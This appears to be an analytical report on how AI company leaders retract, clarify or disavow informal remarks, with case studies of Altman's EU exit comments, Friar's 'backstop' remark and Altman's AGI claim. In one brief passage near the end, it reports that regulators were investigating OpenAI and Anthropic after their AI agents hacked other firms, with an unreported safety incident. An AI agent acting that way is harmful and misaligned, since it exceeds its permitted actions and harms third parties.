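# How AI companies disown or walk back their leaders' informal safety remarks

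## What counts as an informal safety remark, and what it means to take one back

An informal safety remark is a statement that a company leader makes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, or about what a company will do to limit them, outside the company's adopted policies, contracts and regulatory filings. Interview answers, social media posts and messages to staff all count. So does most testimony to a legislature, despite the formal setting, because a chief executive who warns senators about extinction has not adopted a company policy. Leaders often go further in such remarks than their companies do in official documents. A walk-back is any later statement that withdraws, narrows or reinterprets an earlier remark. Leaders may try one when a remark causes trouble, as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did in May 2023 after talking about leaving the European Union.

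### Company policy and leaders' talk

The formal counterpart of these remarks is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, divides a framework into four parts: identifying how the models could cause severe harm, setting thresholds, ideally measurable ones, that trigger a response, choosing the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and naming who is responsible for the decision and who checks it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks by mid-2026, but the institute found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. It was still urging Z.ai,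 Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework.

Frameworks are long technical documents that few members of the public will ever read, and ordinary corporate communication offers little information about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimated that 62% acknowledged no AI risks. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but companies in the sample as a whole rarely mentioned misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of what the public hears about misalignment comes from executives talking.

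The best company-by-company evidence comes from the "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement" indicator in the same safety index. It covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders speak about catastrophic outcomes. The evidence includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not formal safety frameworks, because other indicators cover them.

In 2025, the gap between public statements about extreme AI risks was widest at Google. The Future of Life Institute found that corporate communications rarely mentioned these risks, and that the leaders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discussed them regularly in interviews while Google's own leaders did not. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing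 out. The two leaders emphasized different risks, and neither remark was company policy.

xAI published nothing on extreme risks outside its framework, but its founder, Elon Musk, told senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and a year later he estimated a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said equally little as a company, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. According to the institute's summer 2025 edition, DeepSeek and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks at all, though by the winter one of its researchers had warned a conference about AI's effects on society. Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discussed extreme risks.

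Altman's remarks drifted over a decade. He said in 2015 that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", asked senators for federal licensing in 2023, and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". A leader can also sound more optimistic than the company. In a 2025 blog post Altman described the coming transition as "impressive but manageable", and a few months later OpenAI itself published a text treating the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Reassurances count as safety remarks too, and a leader may have to walk them back. At Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed existential worries as "complete B.S."

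Anthropic was the company whose leaders and corporate communications both regularly raised extreme risks. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute saw the two diverging. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was issuing his sharpest warnings yet, while a new version of the company's framework had weakened its unilateral commitments.

These findings need some care because the institute campaigns on the issue (it issued the statement that Zhang signed) and its indicator rewards leaders for sounding the alarm. Its evidence sheets also list quotations rather than counts, so "rarely" and "regularly" are judgements. But the quotations are easy to check, and they support the more modest claim that at several companies, a leader's informal remarks were the main public source on what the company's top people feared.

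Other people use those remarks to support their own arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei, Altman and Musk to show that company leaders accept the danger. If a leader withdraws a remark, such an argument loses some of its support, or at least its readers need to know how much of the remark the leader still stands by.

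### One sentence, taken back four ways

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says on a podcast, "If our next model fails its bioweapons test, we will shut the project down," and investors complain. She or her company could respond in at least four ways.

- A retraction is a walk-back in which the speaker says that the earlier remark was wrong or no longer holds. "I said we would shut the project down. We won't, and I shouldn't have said it."
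- In a clarification the speaker says that listeners misunderstood the remark or that she worded it badly, without calling its substance wrong. "By 'shut down' I meant that we would hold the release until we had fixed the problem."
- A disavowal is a statement that the remark does not speak for the company. "She was speaking in a personal capacity. The company has made no such decision."
- A disavowal can also concern the speaker's own considered view. "I was thinking aloud at the end of a long interview. It isn't what I believe when I sit down with the question."

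After the retraction, everybody knows they can no longer expect a shutdown. After the clarification, listeners can still hold her to a smaller commitment, a delay. The company's disavowal leaves her own intention in place, which is awkward if she is the person who would order the shutdown. The last reply rules out one view without stating another, so the obvious follow-up is to ask what she does believe.

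In *Actually, Scratch That!*, the philosopher Laura Caponetto treats retraction as a second speech act that cancels the obligations and entitlements created by the first. It works only from that point on, so it doesn't erase the remark or any anger or relief it caused. A speaker can retract only her own words, must reach the audience that relied on them, and must afterwards act consistently with having taken them back. Retracting a remark therefore means accepting responsibility for it, so "I never said it" doesn't count. Caponetto's example is Donald Trump, who in 2014 called a newspaper quotation comparing wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing "a total misquote". She classes this as a denial, along with "I didn't promise", because in each case the speaker is trying to avoid responsibility for an act rather than cancel it.

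The rule that speakers can retract only their own words is harder to apply to organisations. In 2018 the head of Amnesty International withdrew an award that the organisation had given Aung San Suu Kyi nine years earlier, before he held the post. Caponetto counts this as a proper retraction because Amnesty was the speaker both times. By the same reasoning, a spokesperson can take back a chief executive's remark only if the chief executive was speaking for the company.

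Disavowal is weaker than it sounds, because the original act still stands. *On Disavowal* (Grace Paterson, 2023) distinguishes it from denial and retraction with the example of a host whose enemy turns up at a party. The host first denies the invitation, saying "I didn't invite you!" Shown the invitation, he tries to retract it. When the other guests protest, he disavows it, letting the enemy stay but calling the invitation a clerical error. For Paterson, a speaker fully disavows an act by admitting it, condemning it and explaining what went wrong. Someone who disavows a promise to water a neighbour's plants still has to water them. A company that says "that was a personal view" may be doing none of those three things, and it is hard to see why its statement should release anyone from more than a full disavowal does.

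Announcing a retraction may not be enough either. Quill Kukla argues in *The Ethics of Retraction* that a retraction succeeds only when the people affected accept it in practice, and that nobody can retract to one audience while acting as if the words still held for another. By that standard, an executive who tells investors that a pledge no longer applies but lets regulators keep relying on it has not retracted it.

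### Forecasts, opinions, intentions and promises

How much a speaker can take back depends on what kind of statement she made. If she made a forecast ("the model will probably fail"), she owes listeners her reasons, but she may drop it when the evidence changes without wronging anyone. An opinion ("any company ought to stop at that point") is similar, except that no event will settle it. A stated intention ("we plan to stop") reports a plan that may change, but listeners who have acted on it can fairly expect to be told if it does. A claim can sometimes still serve as evidence after the speaker withdraws it. Kukla discusses an imagined environmental scientist who blames a paint factory for a mass death of trout, then takes it back while being considered for a well-paid job at the company. He no longer vouches for the claim, but others can still reasonably cite him for it.

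A promise ("you have my word that we will stop") is different because, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the act of promising itself seems to create the obligation. Roth notes in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that the person who received the promise is in a special position to release the one who gave it. A promise to the general public is harder to cancel because no single recipient can grant that release. The difficult distinction is between an intention and a promise. Under American contract law, as *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* describes it, the test is whether the speaker showed an intention in a way that justified the other side in understanding it as a commitment. What listeners could fairly understand therefore matters, not what the speaker privately meant. Outside the law, a commitment is similarly a statement that binds the speaker or company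 to a course of action and that others may reasonably rely on.

### Benoit's typology of image repair

Speech-act theory explains what a walk-back cancels. The standard reference on what it does to the speaker's reputation is *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, by the communication scholar William Benoit (1997). Benoit argues that a company's image suffers only if an audience holds it responsible for an act and finds the act offensive, so a defender can try to change either judgment. He sorts the possible replies into five strategies, with examples from oil spills, cola pricing and car repairs. The right-hand column below applies these strategies to the invented podcast remark.

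| Benoit's strategy | What the accused argues | How it might sound after the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | It did not happen, or someone else did it | "They misquoted me." From the company: "She spoke for herself." |
| Evading responsibility | Provocation, lack of information or control, accident, good intentions | "I was thinking aloud." |
| Reducing offensiveness | The act was less serious than it looks, differs from something worse, or sits beside good deeds | "I meant a delay." "It was never a promise." "Look at our published framework." |
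| Corrective action | We will repair the damage or prevent a repeat | "We have now written a rule on failed tests, and it replaces what I said." |
| Mortification (apology) | We did wrong and ask forgiveness | "I was wrong to say it, and I'm sorry." |

An honest change of mind ("I meant it, and then the facts changed") doesn't fit naturally in any row, since the speaker admits the remark without conceding any offence. Benoit also holds that perceptions matter more than reality in image repair, so a reply can rescue a reputation without resolving the question of the bioweapons test.

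Researchers have not settled which strategy works best. *Prescribing versus describing* compared the five strategies in an experiment on a product-harm crisis and found that reducing offensiveness helped a company's reputation most. In *No Excuses*, Bagley, Stein and colleagues argue for apology and corrective action. Benoit advises a company at fault to admit it immediately, but concedes that an apology may invite lawsuits. That risk gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a clarification, whether or not it is accurate.

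### Questions for judging a walk-back

The order matters, because a mistake early on spoils the later answers.

1. What exactly did the leader say? Find the recording, the post or the full message, and keep any "if" or "might" that a headline dropped.
2. What does the follow-up withdraw? Set the two statements side by side and mark which words of the first the speaker has contradicted, narrowed or simply left alone.
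3. Does the context change the meaning? A complaint about missing context is worth something only if the surrounding words point to a different reading.
4. For whom did the leader speak? A chief executive who says "we" about a decision that she controls is poorly placed to claim a personal capacity, meaning that she spoke as an individual and not for her employer.
5. Was it a commitment? Ask whether a reasonable listener could have relied on it. US law uses the term puffery for statements too vague or promotional to rely on, and plenty of safety talk is just that.
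6. Which document does the company say governs instead? Read it, check its date, and see whether it covers the point at all.
7. Did the speaker give a reason for changing? Leaders risk an audience cost, the loss of approval or trust that follows from saying one thing and then saying or doing another, and this tempts them to present a change as no change. A stated reason is at least something that outsiders can check.

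## Establish what was said and what was withdrawn: Altman on leaving the EU, May 2023

In late May 2023, news outlets reported that Sam Altman had threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union and had backed down within two days. A close reading of his original remarks and his later statement shows that he backed down from much less than the headlines suggested. The case is good practice for the first two questions on the list above, what he said and which of those words he later withdrew, because both texts are short, three newsrooms reported the original remarks, and OpenAI's conduct over the next three and a half years is easy to trace.

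### Three reports of the London remarks

Altman was touring Europe to meet heads of government and promote his company. The EU was drafting its AI Act, a law to regulate AI systems according to the risk they pose. Members of the European Parliament had agreed on a draft earlier in May but still had to negotiate the final text with the member states. On Wednesday 24 May, Altman spoke on stage at University College London and to reporters at the event.

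TIME published the fullest account, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Altman said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording. He said of its provisions for "high risk" systems, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't ..." He added that OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He also called the law "not inherently flawed".

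Reuters asked about the draft EU AI Act as a whole. In its story, which Rappler carried, Altman said the current draft "would be over-regulating", but that OpenAI had heard "it's going to get pulled back". He suggested doing that by changing the definition of general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems with many possible uses. Reuters paraphrased him on leaving the EU, reporting that OpenAI might consider it if it could not comply, but would try to comply first.

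The Financial Times published its version on Thursday. An Associated Press story on Courthouse News quoted the key line from it: OpenAI "will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating". The Verge's summary of the same article, excerpted on downes.ca, adds that Altman had "many concerns" and thought the details really mattered.

All three newsrooms report that Altman said OpenAI would try to comply first and would leave the EU only if it could not. Only Reuters includes his sentence about over-regulation, but it was not a slip, because the Associated Press also heard him warn the audience on stage against overregulating too early. Only TIME includes his remark about technical limits, so no single report is complete.

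Later coverage introduced errors. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* credited TIME's quotation to Reuters, and SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023) wrongly placed the London visit on Thursday. Those errors are fairly harmless. But six weeks later, The Japan Times (2023) reported Altman as saying OpenAI would leave if compliance "proved too difficult", which changes the meaning, because a company can comply with difficult rules if it is willing to pay to do so. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe* concluded that Europe was not a make-or-break region for him, which none of his quoted words support. The earliest reports by people who heard him are the safest sources.

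### Why the "high risk" label mattered

The draft Act imposed heavy duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on high-risk systems. These included systems intended for recruitment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, and its maker may never learn how people use it.

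The dispute was over who should carry the duties. Classifying risk by use would put most of the burden on the company that built a recruitment tool, for example, while classing the model itself as high risk would make OpenAI carry the burden for everything anyone did with it. OpenAI had long argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high risk. A developer that cannot list a model's uses would also struggle to test and document the model for each use, which is presumably what Altman meant by technical limits.

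Many reports instead attributed his complaint to a proposed duty to disclose copyrighted material used in training, but none of his quoted remarks in London mention it. He objected to that duty a few days later, in a Politico interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Ramping Up His EU Charm Offensive*, saying that to "legally warrant every piece of copyrighted content" was harder than it sounded. He therefore had two objections, and his talk of leaving was tied to the one he raised in London.

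### The replies from Brussels

Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for industry, answered on Thursday with a post that linked to the Financial Times article. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote, as quoted in an Agence France-Presse report carried by Malay Mail (2023). He described the blackmail as a claim that Europe was holding up the rollout of generative AI, but Altman does not make that claim in any of the three reports. Breton also promoted his proposal for a voluntary pact to help companies prepare for the law. He told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

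Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft responded in a Reuters story, published by Daily Sabah as *ChatGPT maker's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them. She added that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". She and Altman both accepted that a company unable to comply would have to leave, but they disagreed about whether the law or the product would be at fault.

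Dragos Tudorache, who was leading the drafting in Parliament, disputed the forecast and saw no "dilution happening anytime soon". He said the new provisions were mainly about transparency, which no company should shy away from. His point about transparency answers the copyright objection better than the high-risk one. He also invited Altman to Parliament. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, expected some amendments but no change of direction. Two sources told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels that week, and OpenAI did not comment.

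### "No plans to leave"

Altman followed up with a short post on Twitter. He described a "very productive week of conversations in europe about how to best regulate AI!" and wrote that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

Outlets disagree about the date of Altman's post. DW and the Associated Press give Friday, and ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023) reproduces the post with the date 26 May. Fox Business and TheWrap, both American, give Thursday night. Both dates are correct, because the post went up early on Friday in Europe, when it was still Thursday night in California (7 a.m. in Paris is 10 p.m. the previous day in California). Daily Sabah's story, last updated shortly after 1 p.m. Turkish time on Friday, about 3 a.m. in California, already quoted it. SiliconANGLE wrongly states that the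 post came a day after the remark, because it relies on an incorrect date for the London visit. The post came about a day and a half after the remark, and Breton made his accusation in between.

Later that Friday Altman expanded on the post in a speech in Paris. Gizmodo quoted him as saying "We plan to comply" and reported that OpenAI wanted to offer services in Europe and to "make sure we're technically able to". He does not say in these quotes that he had not been serious about leaving, though Gizmodo interpreted them that way. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Says He Plans to Comply With EU Regulation* (2023) also quotes him as saying that most proposals on licensing and safety standards made "total sense". He was speaking about proposals around the world, so he was not endorsing the EU draft.

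### Remark and post, clause by clause

The side-by-side comparison works best when the remark is split into the smallest claims that could be true or false on their own. If the follow-up doesn't address a claim, that claim counts as unchanged, however friendly the rest of the follow-up sounds.

| Altman in London, 24 May | Altman's post, 26 May | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We will try" to comply | Nothing | Left alone, and strengthened in Paris to "We plan to comply" |
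| "If we can comply, we will" | "excited to continue to operate here" | Consistent |
| "if we can't, we'll cease operating" | "no plans to leave" | Not contradicted |
| "technical limits to what's possible" | Nothing | Left alone, and repeated in substance in Paris |
| The draft "would be over-regulating" | A "productive week" of talks on regulation | Left alone |
| The draft is "going to get pulled back" | Nothing | Left alone |

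The third row made the headlines. In London, Altman said what OpenAI would do if a certain event occurred, and on Friday he said what it was planning at the time. These statements are compatible, because a company can have no plans to leave and still intend to leave if that event occurs. Altman had never announced a plan to leave, so he didn't retract anything by denying one.

In this report's terms, Altman's post comes closest to a clarification. The words "of course" suggest that nobody should have expected OpenAI to leave, although Altman never said that anyone had misunderstood him. The post was not a retraction, which would have required a statement like "OpenAI will comply with the final Act, whatever is in it" or "I was wrong to talk about leaving". No cautious chief executive would have promised the first while the law was unfinished, but Altman could have said the second.

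Still, a reader who sees "no plans to leave" in a post the day after a public row will naturally conclude that leaving has been ruled out. Reuters wrote that Altman was reversing his threat. He got most of the benefit of a retraction without withdrawing anything he had said in London.

### A threat withdrawn, or a statement of the obvious?

DW called the post a U-turn, and ITPro wrote that Altman had "reneged on threats". The London remarks were arguably a threat. Lawmakers were still negotiating, and Altman complained about the draft and told Reuters which definition they might change in the same conversation. OpenAI would also have decided for itself whether it could comply.

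The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) took the opposite view, that Altman "was just stating the obvious", because a company that cannot meet the legal conditions for selling a product has to stop selling it. The Decoder ruled out the possibility that OpenAI would give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer quoted by Reuters, also considered an exit unlikely. The day before the London event, in an interview that TIME published, Altman had said he was looking for a site for a European research and engineering office.

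Even if the size of the EU market meant that nobody expected OpenAI to leave, Altman's remark could still have been a weak threat. Whether it was one depends more on what he meant by "can't". If he meant that no developer of such models could meet the requirements, he was only saying that the law would force OpenAI to leave. If he meant that OpenAI could meet them but would rather not, leaving would have been a choice, and telling lawmakers about it while they were writing the rules put pressure on them. The phrase "technical limits" fits the first meaning better. His suggestion of a new definition fits both, since a company would ask for one in either case.

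Altman's words were a conditional warning, and their timing made them useful as lobbying. "U-turn" is a poor description of what followed, because his later post is compatible with everything he had said. The Decoder's reading is more accurate about the exit but leaves out the rest of his remarks. He did not withdraw his claims that the draft over-regulated and that lawmakers would weaken it, both of which were open to dispute while the law was being negotiated.

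### OpenAI's lobbying on the draft

Company documents can show whether a leader's criticism was offhand or a settled position. On 20 June 2023, Perrigo (2023) published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that OpenAI made the high-risk argument almost a year before the London remarks.

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source recalled that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", the complaint Altman later made in public. That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways.

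In the paper, OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed generative systems as high risk if their output could pass for authentic human work, preferring to rely on a separate duty to label AI-generated content. It asked for exceptions in employment and education, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count as high risk. And it wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

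The text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted both the disputed amendment and the earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the draft had changed a lot since then. A spokesperson said the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

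These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence that it caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. Parliament's draft already contained rules for foundation models when Altman arrived in London, so his remarks there cannot have produced them. The documents are very useful for judging the walk-back, though. They show that the criticism Altman did not withdraw was his company's written position, while the talk of leaving, which everyone took him to have withdrawn, appears only in his conversations with reporters.

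Altman's relations with Breton recovered quickly. The Japan Times reported that they met in late June and agreed that they were aligned on regulation. Others continued to push for softer rules. Fortune (2023) reported during the final talks in December that France and Germany opposed rules they thought would handicap their own AI companies.

### The final Act and OpenAI's position on it

The EU passed the Act in March 2024. It gave general-purpose models separate rules in two tiers, rather than classing them as high risk by default. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises these rules. Article 53 requires all providers of such models to document them and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" to assess and limit that risk. Altman therefore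 got the structure OpenAI had argued for. Tudorache also had a point, since the most capable models got their own safety duties.

In February 2025 Altman dropped the condition, at least in public. Asked about the Act at a university in Berlin, he answered, "We will comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people," according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* (2025). This statement conflicts with "if we can't, we'll cease operating" far more than the 2023 post did, because it is unconditional. But the law was now final, so he could know what he was agreeing to. He still criticized the Act, warning of economic effects and saying he wanted to launch products in Europe as quickly as elsewhere.

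OpenAI took a similar line in July 2025, when it announced that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of methods for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company made its signature subject to formal approval of the current version and complained that regulation had too often drawn the most attention in Europe. OpenAI signed after the code was approved. Meta declined to sign, so signing was a real choice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). A year later, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

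OpenAI also stayed in the European market and expanded. It opened its first mainland European office in Paris, as OpenAI noted on its own forum. In August 2026 it began rolling out ads in ChatGPT across 31 European markets, according to GadgetBond's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in 31 European markets* (2026). Later that month the EU put ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its Digital Services Act, which covers online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the bloc. OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT's search function is about 159.1 million monthly users, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

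Some OpenAI products have reached Europeans late or incomplete. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that the company had launched its Astra model without an EU data zone, a limitation for European buyers. Its always-on assistant, Dots, opened to EU consumers only on 2 December 2026, and payments through it remained limited to the United States, according to 송 (2026) in *오픈AI 챗GPT Dots, 유럽 소비자에게 처음 열렸지만 결제 기능은 미국에 묶였다*. Such gaps can have many causes besides the AI Act. Still, anyone checking whether a company has "left" a market should look for them, because a company gives up much less by withholding a feature than by closing a service.

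Staying in Europe does not prove that OpenAI complies with the Act. The Commission had no power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

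In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a safety incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. In October *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this. In late November the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

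## Test a clarifying post against the original words and the company's own papers

Altman's post about staying in the EU was only a few lines long, and most clarifying posts are about as short. In them, the speaker replaces a word from the original remark or gives it a new meaning. People who liked the remark can assume she still holds roughly the same view, and people who disliked it get something close to a concession, so she keeps some goodwill on both sides. Reporters get a newer quote, which is often blunter than the original.

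A clarifying post can be honest, since people do pick the wrong word on stage. A reader can check this by comparing the new wording with the full original remark and with what the company had already written on the subject. Papers from before the controversy are the best evidence, because nobody wrote them to end it.

### Sarah Friar's "backstop"

The most fully documented clarifying post is about money, not safety. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at a Wall Street Journal conference about paying for AI chips. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. People were already asking where the rest of the money would come from.

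*OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, transcribes the exchange. Friar said OpenAI was looking for "an ecosystem of banks, private equity", and maybe governments. Interviewer Sarah Krouse asked whether she meant a federal subsidy. Friar said she meant "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would lower the cost of borrowing and increase the loan-to-value ratio. "So some federal backstop for chip investment?" Krouse asked. "Exactly," said Friar. Asked about talks with the White House, Friar said the White House often sought OpenAI's expert view but that there was nothing to announce, "nothing that's going on right now".

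A government that guarantees a loan promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Because the lender takes less risk, it charges less interest and lends a larger share of what the chips cost (the loan-to-value ratio). A company buying $10 billion of chips has to find $5 billion elsewhere if it can borrow 50% of the price, but only $2 billion if a guarantee raises that share to 80%. If the company fails, taxpayers cover the lender's losses. In *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, Duffy compared the arrangement to parents co-signing a lease. Many people disliked the idea of doing that for a private company valued at $500 billion.

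Friar posted on LinkedIn the same day that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she explained that her use of the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Her point, she said, was that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which the private sector and government have to build together. She also said that the full clip of her answer showed this.

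The full clip supports her less than she suggested. Even without the word "backstop", the transcript still contains "guarantee" and an explanation of loan-to-value that makes sense only if someone is guaranteeing a loan. Straight after confirming Krouse's summary, she did talk about national strategy and competition with China, but she offered them as reasons for the government to help. The clip does support her in one respect, because she never said that OpenAI had applied for a guarantee, and "nothing that's going on right now" fits well enough with "not seeking".

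Friar's post has the form of a clarification, because she blamed her choice of word. It also withdrew the proposal she had just confirmed, which is why Duffy called the remark "since-retracted" and The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* said she had retracted it. After the post, nobody could expect her to defend a guarantee for OpenAI's debts. But she never said that the idea was bad, or that she had held it.

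### OpenAI's letter to the White House

Altman followed on Thursday with a much longer post, which CIOL (2025) quotes at length. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote. He said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, and that other companies would carry on if OpenAI failed. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted the same day that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

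Altman also said what he did want governments to do. They could build and own computing capacity, with the benefits going to the public, and they might have to act as a last resort in a catastrophe such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country. Dataconomy quotes him as calling chip factories in the United States "the one area where we have discussed loan guarantees".

The headlines shifted to Altman's position. The Journal had titled its video of the interview "OpenAI CFO Would Support Federal Backstop for Chip Investments". By Thursday afternoon, Bloomberg was running *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), and The Standard led with his idea of government-built infrastructure. A reader who came to the subject a day late would have seen the denial before the original remark.

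On Friday, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) described a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 27 October, nine days before Friar's interview. In the letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made two financial requests that bear directly on the posts.

The first was to extend a tax credit, originally for semiconductor manufacturing, to AI servers, AI data centers and grid equipment. The credit is worth 35% of a qualifying investment, so a company investing $1 billion would save $350 million in tax. Lehane wrote that the change would "lower the effective cost of capital". Friar had described the benefit of a backstop in nearly the same terms.

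His second request was for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to help American manufacturers expand. He said China was distorting the markets for copper, aluminum, electrical steel, rare earths and semiconductor inputs, and that direct funding could shorten the wait for transformers and other grid components.

Altman's main denial passes this test. The letter asks for loan guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI's data centers. His claim about "the one area" is weaker, because Lehane had proposed loan guarantees for much more than chip factories. Perhaps by "discussed" Altman meant talks with officials about particular deals, not written recommendations, but few readers of the post would have drawn that distinction.

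A September white paper is more awkward for both executives. According to PYMNTS, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI used the paper to argue for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips at scale. That is very close to "some federal backstop for chip investment". If the report is accurate, Friar was describing something her company had already recommended for the industry, and the word "backstop" had muddied her point very little.

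Each denial also contains a limiting word, "our" in Friar's "our infrastructure commitments" and "OpenAI" in Altman's "OpenAI datacenters". Senator Warren (2026) observed in a January letter to Altman that he did not appear to have rejected loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole. She noted that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. A guarantee on a partner's loan would help OpenAI a great deal, and it's unclear whether Altman's sentence rules one out. Warren asked whether OpenAI still stood by everything in the October letter, and what it had discussed with the government about guarantees for data centers. Those are the right questions, though she was campaigning against a bailout and she treats tax credits, loans and guarantees as more alike than they are.

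A tax credit costs the government a predictable share of each investment, while a loan guarantee may cost nothing for years and then a large sum if the borrower defaults. Altman therefore had grounds for saying, in a follow-up that PYMNTS quotes, that wider industrial support was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". Tom's Hardware wrote, fairly, that OpenAI was still seeking federal support, just not for itself directly. The two posts were accurate about loan guarantees, but anyone who took them to mean that OpenAI wanted no public money behind the AI build-out was mistaken.

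### "A spiritual statement, not a literal one"

Altman has also recast a remark as a different kind of statement without changing its words. In a Forbes profile published on 3 February 2026 (online as *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* and in the February/March print issue as *The Alchemist of AI*), he said, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by Gizmodo.

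A few days later Altman told Forbes, "I meant that as a spiritual statement, not a literal one." techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reproduces the passage, including his concession that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" though probably not a big one. The original remark and the clarification appeared in the same article, so he had changed his account before the public could react to the first version.

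"Spiritual" is a poor replacement because no test result or product could show a spiritual claim to be false. Altman's concession about breakthroughs is much more useful because readers can hold him to it. If several breakthroughs were still missing, OpenAI had not "basically" built AGI, and it was "very close" only if he expected them to arrive quickly. The concession partly retracts his original claim, though he presented the whole reply as an explanation of what he had meant.

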